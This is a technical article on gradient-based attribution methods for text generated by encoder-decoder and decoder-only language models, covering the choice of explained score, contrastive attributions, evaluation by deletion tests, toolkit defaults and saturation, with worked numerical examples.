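# Reliability of gradient attributions for generated text in encoder-decoder and autoregressive models

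## How gradient attribution works and why generated text complicates it

Gradient attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to its output. They use calculus to find how strongly a number the network computes, such as the score for one class, responds to a small change in each part of the input. For text, the parts are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the result is an attribution map with one score per token. Researchers use these maps to debug models, look for bias in translations, and find the part of a prompt that led to a bad answer.

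*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) traces gradient attribution to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's work on image classification, which looked for the pixels that most affected a class score. An image classifier makes one decision per picture, so one attribution map is enough. A model that writes a forty-word summary makes a separate prediction for every token, and each prediction depends on the tokens before it. Someone has to decide what counts as "the output" before computing a gradient, and the same method gives different maps depending on that decision.

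### How the models generate text

Most current text generators are transformers, networks in which the representation of each token draws on the representations of other tokens through a mechanism called attention. A transformer first replaces every token with its embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers learned in training. At the other end, the network gives each item in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

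$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so a change in any one logit moves every probability.

The original transformer was an encoder-decoder model, built for translation. Its encoder reads the whole source text $x$ and produces one vector per source token. Its decoder then writes the output $y$ one token at a time. At each step the decoder draws on two things: the encoder's vectors, through cross-attention, and the prefix, meaning the tokens it has already generated, through self-attention that blocks any view of later positions. The probability of the whole output is the product of the next-token probabilities:

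$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Decoder-only models, such as the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, have no separate encoder. The prompt and the prefix form a single sequence that grows by one token per step, and the same product applies with the prompt in place of $x$. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that each step is then an ordinary classification over the vocabulary, so any attribution method built for classifiers can explain one generated token. Attribution becomes harder from the second token on, because the input then includes tokens the model generated.

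The product formula also works for text that already exists. In fixed-response scoring, which the literature often calls teacher forcing, we feed a model its own finished output and read the probability of each token without generating again. Attribution normally uses this method because the tokens must stay fixed while their probabilities change.

### From a gradient to one score per token

The explained score, $S$, is the number under study. For a token with embedding $e_i$, the gradient $g_i = \partial S / \partial e_i$ is a vector with one entry for each entry of $e_i$, giving the rate at which $S$ changes with that entry. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all input tokens, so these methods need little computation.

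A reader wants one score per token, though, and not 512 of them. The gradient norm, also called saliency, takes the length of the gradient vector:

$$\text{norm}_i = \lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and sums the products, which is a dot product and can be negative:

$$\text{GI}_i = e_i \cdot g_i = \textstyle\sum_k e_{ik}\, g_{ik}$$

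Integrated gradients needs a reference input $e'$ that stands for missing information, such as zero vectors or padding tokens. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the real input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

These scores, summed over all tokens, equal the difference between $S$ at the real input and $S$ at the reference. In practice, a finite sum approximates the integral. Walker and Ewetz use 20 steps, and Ding and Koehn (2021) use 100 in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. The method is one way to address saturation, in which a small change to an input barely changes the output even though removing that input would change it a lot.

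The three formulas measure different things. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, the fastest rate at which $S$ can change as the embedding moves in any direction. Gradient × input, $e_i \cdot g_i$, estimates how much $S$ would fall if $e_i$ were replaced with zeros. The estimate is exact if $S$ is linear between the real embedding and the zero vector. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that it equals integrated gradients with a single step.

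A toy model shows how much they can differ. Let the explained score be a weighted sum over three tokens with two-dimensional embeddings, $S = w_A \cdot e_A + w_B \cdot e_B + w_C \cdot e_C$. The gradient at each token is then its weight vector.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Norm of the products | Change in S if zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
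| A | (0.4, −0.3) | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 | 1.70 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | +1 |

The gradient norm ranks the tokens A, C, B, but gradient × input ranks them B, A, C. Token A has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because its two products cancel. Since this model is linear, gradient × input exactly matches the effect of zeroing each token, and integrated gradients from a zero reference gives the same three numbers. In a real transformer, which is nonlinear, these measures can differ.

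The "norm of the products" column is included because the name gradient × input is used for more than one calculation. Some software computes the elementwise products but then takes their length instead of their sum. The result is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token pushed for or against the output. In the toy model, taking the length raises token A's score from 0 to 1.70, close to the highest score.

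Evidence on which reduction works better is limited and mixed. Ding and Koehn tried a vector norm on language models in a preliminary study, found it much worse than the dot product and dropped it. For translation, Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared the norm with a plain average over dimensions and found the norm better every time. They judged maps by how much they helped a second, smaller model reproduce a translation. Ding and Koehn checked maps against English grammar, so the two results may not conflict.

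### The attribution table

Applying any of these formulas to one generated token produces a step map, with a score for every source or prompt token and every prefix token. The step maps for successive generated tokens stack into a table. The usual tool for this is Inseq, an open-source Python library that Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues introduced in *Inseq* (2023) and that works with both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. It generates an output, or accepts one from the user, and attributes it step by step. In the Inseq tutorial, a 13-token English sentence with a 12-token French translation yields 13 × 12 × 512 numbers. By default, the library takes the norm over the 512 embedding dimensions and then rescales the scores for each generated token to sum to one.

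Sarti and colleagues give a real example from the translation model M2M-100, which translated "her" in the English sentence "The teacher loses her job" as the Dutch *zijn*, "his". The table below rearranges their gradient × input scores so that each output token has its own row, and the last column shows that token's probability.

| Output | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | Probability |
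| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | | 0.69 |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | | 0.28 |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | | 0.35 |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | | 0.65 |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

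The rows sum to less than 1, probably because the printed table omits special tokens such as the end-of-sentence mark. In the row for *zijn*, the source word "teacher" gets only 0.03, while the Dutch *leraar*, a male teacher, gets 0.13. Sarti and colleagues take this as a sign that the model tends to use masculine forms and that it continued in the masculine after writing *leraar*.

Anyone who wants a single map for the whole sentence has three choices to make.

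The obvious scores to differentiate for each row are the token's logit, probability and log-probability, which give different gradients. Inseq differentiates the probability by default. Interpreto, a newer library described in *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), defaults to the logit because softmax makes each token's probability depend on the logits of the whole vocabulary. A user can also differentiate a contrast, such as the probability of *zijn* minus that of *haar* ("her").

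**How to combine the rows.** The rows can be kept separate so that the reader picks an output token, as in Interpreto's display. *ICX360* (2025), which presents a rival toolkit, objects that scoring every generated token fragments the explanation, which is a fair criticism for long answers. The common alternative is to add up the rows. In the Dutch example, the totals for the five source columns are 0.27, 0.45, 0.59, 0.62 and 0.60. The last three are almost equal, even though each of those words clearly has the highest source score in the row for its own translation. The order of operations also matters. With dot products, summing the rows gives the same map as differentiating the summed score. With norms it does not, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel only if they are summed before the norm is taken.

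Walker and Ewetz describe the usual practice as setting the prefix columns to zero and summing what remains. For the Dutch sentence, this discards 1.23 of the 3.76 units of attribution printed above, about a third, including the 0.13 on *leraar* that suggested an explanation for the error. Inseq makes prefix attribution optional for encoder-decoder models. In a decoder-only model, the prompt and the prefix form one sequence and are scored together. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "To innovate one should", which a model completes with "think outside the box". The score on "innovate" falls from 0.7 for "think" to 0.15 for "box", as the earlier words of the idiom receive more of the attribution.

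Longer outputs make these problems worse. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives noise accumulating across generation steps as one reason gradient methods are hard to apply to decoder-only models.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the deletion test

In the row for *zijn*, the source word with the highest score is "her". This looks sensible to anyone who knows both languages, since *zijn* is supposed to translate "her". A map is plausible when it matches what people expect, and faithful when it matches what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness, and this map looks plausible even though the model got the pronoun wrong. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that may recognize a car by the road under it. A test that rewards maps for highlighting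 the car will then penalize the map that correctly highlights the road.

Ding and Koehn based a plausibility test for language models on grammatical agreement. When a model predicts a plural verb, the noun that a plausible attribution map scores highest should also be plural. They replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, so that other reasons for choosing a verb would not interfere. On newspaper sentences where a transformer predicted the correct verb number, gradient × input passed 55.1% of the time, while scores drawn at random would have passed 54.6%. Integrated gradients reached 74.1%, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, reached 85.1%. A failure could mean that the map is wrong or that the model uses the wrong noun, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

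Faithfulness is harder to define. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most work either defines it loosely, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or equates it with a particular test. The paper's own definition requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within some tolerance, and that the interventions be of a kind that occurred in training. It argues that gradient methods fail the first requirement because they measure sensitivity to a tiny change, which is not the same as the effect of a larger edit.

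The most common check is the deletion test, which removes tokens in order from highest to lowest score and records how far the probability of the original output falls at each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced this form of the test for images, blanking out pixels. Walker and Ewetz's version for language models replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, one after another, while keeping the response fixed. The choice of replacement can itself distort the result.

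Two numbers summarize the resulting curve, and for both of them lower is better. RISE, which takes its name from the explanation method in Petsiuk and colleagues' paper, is the area under the curve of probability against the share of input removed. It uses only the order of the scores. MAS, short for magnitude aligned scoring, comes from Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*. It adds a penalty for the gap, at each step, between the probability that remains (rescaled to run from 1 to 0) and the share of total attribution that remains:

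$$\text{MAS} = \text{mean}(P_k) + \text{mean}\,\lvert P_k - D_k \rvert$$

Here $P_k$ is the rescaled probability after $k$ removals and $D_k$ is the share of attribution still in place. For example, removing a prompt's four tokens one by one might lower the probability from 1 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A map with scores 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 matches that fall exactly, so its RISE and MAS are both 0.32, the average of the five probabilities. A near-uniform map with scores 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 removes the tokens in the same order and gets the same RISE, but its MAS is 0.49. A flat map can therefore do well on RISE if its tiny differences happen to rank the tokens correctly.

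Neither number means much without a comparison on the same prompts, because prompts differ in how quickly removing any tokens hurts the model's output. For example, Walker and Ewetz report that integrated gradients with summed rows on Llama 3 8B has a RISE of 0.474 on long question-answering prompts and 0.299 on a task of repeating facts. The minimum comparison is with tokens removed in random order.

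## Choosing the score to differentiate: summed logits, log-probabilities and contrasts

A backward pass starts from one number, and an answer of $T$ tokens offers several. Let $z_{t,v}$ be the logit of vocabulary item $v$ at step $t$, $y_t$ the token the model generated at that step, and $p_t$ the probability it gave that token. Researchers mostly choose among four scores:

| Explained score | Formula |
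| --- | --- |
| Summed logits | $\sum_t z_{t,y_t}$ |
| Summed log-probabilities | $\sum_t \log p_t$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ |
| Contrast with an alternative token $f$ at step $t$ | $z_{t,y_t} - z_{t,f}$ |

The summed log-probability is the logarithm of the sequence probability $P$, so by the chain rule $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$. The two gradients differ only by the positive factor $P$, which is the same for every input token, so gradient norm and gradient × input rank the tokens identically under either score. The logarithm is easier to compute with. If each token of a 1,000-token answer has probability 0.9, $P$ is about $10^{-46}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) divides the summed log-probability by the number of output tokens, which doesn't change the ranking but makes short and long answers easier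 to compare.

Integrated gradients behaves differently because $P$ changes along the path from the reference input to the real one, so gradients from different points get different weights. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much the choice of score matters for this method, using tokens in OLMoE-1B-7B's short answers to 120 factual questions. Nguyen compared the rankings of prompt tokens obtained by differentiating the answer tokens' logits, log-probabilities and probabilities. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

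The lowest figure is for two scores whose gradients are parallel at any single input, so the difference must come from the path. Some of it may be numerical error. Nguyen found that on this model, the sum of the integrated gradients attributions differed from the output change it should equal by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. The experiment compared the three rankings only with one another, so it doesn't show which is the most faithful.

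### What softmax does to the gradient

For a single step, we can drop the index $t$ and write the log-probability of the chosen token $y$ as

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the second term gives each logit's gradient multiplied by $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is the probability $p_v$. So

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the average logit gradient over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability. An input token that raises every logit equally gets a large score from the first term, which the second term cancels completely.

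Such a common rise has no effect on the output. If we add the same amount $c$ to every logit, $e^c$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax and cancels. If $c$ depends on the input, the logit's gradient changes by $\nabla c$, while the log-probability's gradient changes by $\nabla c - \sum_v p_v \nabla c$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. Over a whole answer, the summed-logit gradient changes by $\sum_t \nabla c_t$, although the model's predictions stay the same.

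Suppose a model has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and a vocabulary of "yes" and "no". Its logits are $z_{\text{yes}} = 2a$ and $z_{\text{no}} = 0$, so "yes" has probability 0.88. A second model adds $10b$ to both logits.

| Gradient × input for "yes" | Input $a$ | Input $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit, first model | 2 | 0 |
| Logit, second model | 2 | 10 |
| Log-probability, either model | 0.24 | 0 |

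The two models give the same probabilities for every input, and $b$ affects neither model's choice. But the second model's logit map scores $b$ five times as high as $a$.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for image classifiers and concluded that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. I think that is too strong for trained models, because their paper also notes that logit gradients in ordinary classifiers usually look sensible, even though the argument allows them to be anything. They suggest this is because the logits also capture something about how likely the image itself is. The argument does prove that a logit map can go wrong without any sign of it in the predictions. The size of the common shift in a particular language model can be tested by comparing the logit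 map with one that removes the shift.

The shift can also distort the evaluation. In the second model, removing $b$ lowers the logit of "yes" by 10, so a deletion test that measured the logit would give the map a better score for ranking $b$ first. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure probabilities or accuracy.

### How confidence weights the output tokens

Using log-probabilities solves the shift problem but brings in a weighting that is easy to miss. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, the chosen word $y$ and an alternative $f$, and call the difference between their logits the margin, $m = z_y - z_f$. With $p$ for the probability of $y$, the formula above becomes

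$$\nabla \log p = \nabla z_y - p\,\nabla z_y - (1-p)\,\nabla z_f = (1-p)\,\nabla m$$

The margin's gradient contains all the information about which input tokens favoured $y$ over $f$. The factor $1-p$ shrinks this gradient more when the model is more confident, so at $p = 0.99$ only one hundredth of it remains.

Suppose the model writes ten tokens, nine at $p = 0.99$ and one at $p = 0.5$, and all ten margin gradients are equal. The nine confident tokens contribute $9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$ and the uncertain one contributes 0.5, which is $0.5 / 0.59$, or about 85%, of the total. The summed map is therefore close to the step map for the uncertain token alone.

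Summing logits gives the ten tokens equal weight. With two words, the logits split into a common part and a margin, $z_y = c + m/2$ and $z_f = c - m/2$, so the gradient of $z_y$ is $\nabla c + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla m$ whatever the value of $p$. If there is no common shift, each output token supplies 10% of the map, and 90% of the map comes from tokens about which the model had almost no doubt. A common shift adds $\nabla c$ to each token's gradient.

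| Sum over the ten tokens | Factor at $p = 0.99$ | Factor at $p = 0.5$ | Share of the uncertain token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities | 0.01 | 0.5 | 85% |
| Probabilities | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 74% |
| Logits, no common shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The row for probabilities follows from $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so the margin gradient is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The difference between probability and log-probability matters when the explained token wasn't the model's choice. For example, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, attributed the word that came next in a story, to which a model may have assigned a low probability. For a word at $p = 0.01$, the log-probability keeps 99% of the margin gradient and the probability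 keeps about 1%. In their analysis of individual layers, Rahimi and colleagues differentiated the logit, whose gradient has no such factor.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of alternatives, but the same factor appears. Since the probabilities sum to one, we can rewrite the general formula as a sum of comparisons:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_{v \neq y} p_v\, \nabla (z_y - z_v) = (1-p_y) \sum_{v \neq y} \frac{p_v}{1-p_y}\, \nabla (z_y - z_v)$$

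The last sum is the average margin gradient against all the alternatives, with likelier alternatives weighted more heavily. It is also the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating log-odds therefore removes both the confidence factor and the common shift. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proposes log-odds for the related problem of tracing an output to training documents, which uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters. The paper notes that log-odds guarantee a usable signal only at the logits. If the logits barely respond to the quantity being varied, the gradient is still small, and the same applies to input embeddings.

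This weighting is useful for finding which small changes to a prompt would make the whole answer more or less likely, because the log-probabilities of uncertain tokens do change more. It is poorly suited to finding where the confident parts of an answer came from. If a model copies a name from the prompt at $p = 0.99$, that step adds almost nothing to the map, although deleting the name might well have made the copy improbable (a case of saturation). The weighting can also emphasize the wrong tokens for the question being studied. In the Dutch translation above, the model gave *zijn* a probability of 0.65 and *baan*, "job", 0.29. With equal average margin gradients, *baan* would account for 26% of a log-probability sum and *zijn* for only 13%, although *zijn* is the relevant word for a study of gender bias.

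Inseq's default rescaling divides out the confidence factor, along with every other difference in size between rows. Summing the rescaled rows therefore gives each output token the same weight, including tokens for which no input mattered much.

### One backward pass or one per token

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of step $t$'s score at input token $i$, a single backward pass from the summed score returns

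$$g_i = \sum_t g_{i,t}$$

for every input token at once. The entries of these vectors have signs, and entries with opposite signs cancel before anyone sees them. For gradient × input, as noted earlier, adding the step scores afterwards gives the same total, and this also holds for integrated gradients if every step uses the same path. With the gradient norm, the order can even reverse the ranking of two input tokens:

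| Input token | Gradient from output 1 | Gradient from output 2 | Norm of the sum | Sum of the norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 4) | (−4, −3) | 1.41 | 10 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The two gradients at A each have length 5, but they sum to (−1, 1). A therefore ranks far ahead of B if we take norms before adding, but behind B if we add the gradients first. Gradient × input scores can also cancel. If A's embedding is (1, 1), its scores for the two output tokens are 7 and −7, which total zero whether we add before or after multiplying by the input. The effect shows up only if we take the absolute values of the scores before adding them.

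The total is still correct when effects cancel in this way. Suppose the word "briefly" in a prompt makes a long technical term less likely and the full stop after it more likely. Together, the two effects can leave the probability of the whole answer almost unchanged, so the total is near zero. This doesn't show that "briefly" had no influence on the answer. Checking that requires the separate rows for each output token.

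Computing the rows takes more computation because each output token needs its own backward pass. A 500-token answer needs 500 passes instead of one, or 10,000 instead of 20 for integrated gradients with 20 steps. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) chose the faster method in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, which presents a tool that lets users edit a prompt and immediately see the new map. The user selects a word, sentence or longer span of the output. The code adds up the losses of the selected tokens, runs one backward pass and takes the norm of the gradient at each earlier token, so it computes the norm of a sum. A token's loss is its log-probability with the sign reversed, which doesn't affect the norm.

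The tool then adds the norms of neighbouring input tokens to score whole words or sentences. Norms are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and a long sentence can score highly just by containing many tokens with small norms. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that, anecdotally, it caused little trouble in their examples.

### Contrasts

By 2022, language models were good enough that many factors could explain a single predicted word. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Methods such as gradient × input usually gave the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than any of the thousands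 of other verbs with that ending.

Their solution was to explain the choice between the generated token $y$ and a named alternative $f$, which they call the foil:

$$\text{norm}^{*}_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} (z_y - z_f) \rVert_1 \qquad \text{GI}^{*}_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} (z_y - z_f)$$

The subscript 1 means that their norm sums the absolute values of the entries. The subtraction removes whatever supports both tokens equally, including any shift common to all logits. The difference is the same for logits and log-probabilities, $\log p_y - \log p_f = z_y - z_f$, because both log-probabilities subtract the same normalizing term. Its gradient has no confidence factor. A difference of plain probabilities, $p_y - p_f$, also cancels the common shift, but its gradient depends on how probable each of the two tokens is and on the rest of the vocabulary.

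Comparing "barking" with "crying" shifted the explanation to "dog", and comparing "barking" with "walking" shifted the explanation to "stop". The invented numbers below show how this happens. The first row gives each prompt word's contribution to the logit of "barking", and the next three rows subtract the prompt word's contribution to the logit of an alternative.

| Explained score | "dog" | "stop" | "from" |
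| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of "barking" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "barking" minus "crying" | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "walking" | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| "barking" minus "bark" | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The last row assumes probabilities of 0.7 for "barking", 0.2 for "walking" and 0.05 each for "crying" and "bark". It is the sum of the three contrasts, each weighted by the probability of its alternative, as the formula two subsections earlier shows. "Stop" ranks first only because "walking" happened to be the most likely alternative. A log-probability map is also a contrastive map, but the model's probabilities determine the weight of each alternative.

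Yin and Neubig tested their maps on pairs of English sentences that differ by one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Grammar rules identified the word that determines the correct form, here "teenagers". Overall, contrastive maps agreed with these rules better than ordinary maps did for both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Contrastive maps beat random scores in most cases, while ordinary maps did not always do so. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive maps grew with the distance between the determining word and the prediction. Like Ding and Koehn's agreement test, this test measures plausibility, because it assumes that the model uses the word identified by the grammar rules.

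They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without help, 64.0% with gradient × input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The gain is small, and the task favours the contrastive version, which compares the same two words the students had to choose between.

Contrasts are a useful check on other findings. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measured how the scores of relevant words in a question change when the prompt's examples include worked reasoning. It explained only the token that gave the final answer, so there were no rows to add. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the scores fell on all four sets of questions, and they fell for contrastive methods as well as for logit gradients.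 A change in the common shift could have lowered the logit-gradient scores without any change in influence, but it could not have lowered the contrastive scores, because the shift cancels in them.

### Picking the alternative

A contrastive score requires a foil, and the attribution depends on which one is chosen, although some foils give similar maps. Yin and Neubig computed contrastive maps against the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. For the target "black", one group consisted mainly of other colours and another of words such as "Asian", "English" and "American". Changing the foil from "white" to "red" therefore alters the explanation less than changing it from "white" to "English".

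Some studies choose the foil by a fixed rule. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses language models' mistakes on benchmarks, uses the highest-ranked token, among the model's ten most likely, that would have led to a more correct continuation. If there is none, it searches the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, for example Qwen3-8B when the mistake came from Qwen3-4B. If that also fails, a person chooses the foil. This rule suits debugging because it targets the error, but it relies on someone's view of what the model should have written, and a foil from the stronger model may be a token to which the model under study gave little probability.

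Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, use the label with the second-highest logit as the foil. Their normalization for integrated gradients can distort the contrast, because they divide the target's map and the foil's map each by its own Euclidean length before subtracting. Suppose the target's map over two tokens is (4, 3) and the foil's is (0.8, 0.6). The true contrast is (3.2, 2.4), but both maps become (0.8, 0.6) after the division, so their difference is zero even though the evidence supports the target five times as strongly as the foil.

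This may have affected their results. They masked the highest-scored words of a movie review, had a second model fill the gaps, and recorded how much they had to mask before the sentiment label flipped, up to a limit of 50%. In one typical setting, the average was 33.5% for the gradient norm, 44.6% for random scores and 45.7% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients could have done poorly because of the division, the use of only five integration steps or the method itself, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

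Contrasting two whole answers takes more care than contrasting two tokens. The answers share the same tokens and prefixes until they diverge, so those steps cancel exactly. After that, the model reads two different prefixes. The shift common to all logits at a given step can then differ between the answers, and subtracting summed logits no longer removes it. Summed log-probabilities avoid this problem because normalization happens separately at each step. Tenney and colleagues also let users supply an alternative answer, but their tool computes attributions for it alone, without subtracting the original answer's score. The resulting map shows which parts of the prompt would affect the alternative's probability, which is more useful for rewriting a prompt than for explaining the original choice.

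### What the toolkits and recent studies use

Two people can run "gradient attribution" on the same answer with different software and explain different scores without knowing it.

| Tool | Default explained score | What happens to the output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inseq | Probability of each token | Separate maps, rescaled for display |
| Captum, gradient methods | Log-probability of each token | Separate maps plus their signed sum |
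| Interpreto | Logit of each token | Separate maps |
| Sequence Salience | Summed loss of the selected tokens | One map from one backward pass |

Nguyen lists the next-token log-probability as the score that Inseq typically explains, but Inseq's default is "probability", and the function of that name returns the plain softmax value unless the user asks for its logarithm. Inseq also offers contrastive scores, including the logit difference, which is Yin and Neubig's original score according to its documentation.

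Captum is a general explanation library for PyTorch. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani and Yang, 2023) introduced its functions for generated text. For gradient methods, Captum offers only the log-probability as the score to differentiate. It runs the model again for each output token, discards the attributions to earlier output tokens, and sums the signed attributions across the embedding dimensions of each remaining token. It then adds the results for all output tokens. For gradient × input, a single backward pass from the summed log-probability would give the same total with far less computation, but Captum's procedure also gives separate attributions for each output token. For methods that remove parts of the input, the log-probability is the default, but users can choose the sequence probability instead.

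Captum's option to skip tokens, such as punctuation, in a user-supplied answer deserves caution. The code deletes these tokens before scoring the answer, so they are also missing from the prefix, and the probabilities of later tokens are conditioned on a text the model never wrote.

Recent papers, like the software, differ in the score they explain. Nguyen uses the logit of each generated token for most experiments, and also describes a method called Jacobian Scopes, two of whose variants explain the whole predicted distribution or the model's confidence instead of one token. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use the summed log-probability to test whether a model relies on the same words of a question when it answers and when it afterwards explains the answer. They compare the two maps by rank correlation. On one set of commonsense questions, the average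 correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.42 with integrated gradients and 0.18 with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the effects of altering the input at random. Both methods explained the same score, so using the same score does not ensure that different methods give similar results.

The confidence factor also complicates the comparison Admoni and colleagues make between a short multiple-choice answer and an explanation of up to 400 tokens, sampled with some randomness. Uncertain tokens dominate the gradient of the explanation's summed log-probability, and these may be places where several phrasings were possible. A low correlation could then mean that the stated reasons did not produce the answer, or only that the words that influenced the explanation's phrasing differed from those that determined the answer.

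## Saturation and the methods meant to correct it

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the input, so it does not reliably reflect the effect of a large change, such as deleting a word, where the network's response levels off. This happened with the name copied at a probability of 0.99. The response can level off in the final softmax, inside attention and in the activation functions.

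### Where the response goes flat

Suppose again that the vocabulary is "yes" and "no", and that the logit for "yes" is 6 higher. Input token A contributes 5 of this margin and token B contributes 1. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.998. Without A, the margin is 1 and the probability is 0.731, so removing A lowers the log-probability by 0.311 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Gradient × input multiplies A's contribution of 5 by the slope of the log-probability at the current margin, which is 1 − p = 0.0025. The result, 0.012, is 25 times too small because the slope rises to 0.27 as the margin falls to 1.

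| Explained score | Gradient × input for A | Fall after removing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability of "yes" | 0.012 | 0.311 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.012 | 0.266 |
| Logit of "yes", no common shift | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Within this one step, A still ranks above B, but the scores understate the difference between them. A scores five times as high as B. Removing B has an effect of only 0.004 nats, and removing A has an effect 73 times as large.

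The logit comes before the final softmax, so it escapes this form of saturation. It doesn't escape the softmax inside attention. For each position, attention computes a score $s_j$ for every position $j$ it can read, turns the scores into weights $P_j$ with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of value vectors, $y = \sum_j P_j v_j$. The derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = P_j\,(v_j - y)$$

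If one position holds nearly all the weight, $y$ is almost equal to that position's value vector, so the bracket is near zero for that position. For every other position, $P_j$ is near zero. Small changes to the scores therefore have almost no effect on the output. If two positions have values 1 and 0 and the first scores 6 higher, the output is 0.998. If a phrase in the question supplies 5 of that margin, removing it lowers the output by 0.266, but the gradient estimate is again 0.012. The error carries over to any logit computed from $y$.

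The derivative with respect to the value vector is $P_j$, which is close to 1 for the chosen position. When attention is saturated, the copied content therefore keeps its gradient, while the words that determined which position was chosen receive almost none. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. The names supply the candidate answers, and the phrase "the author of the play" in the question selects one. If the selection is saturated, a gradient map can give the selected name a high score and the phrase almost none.

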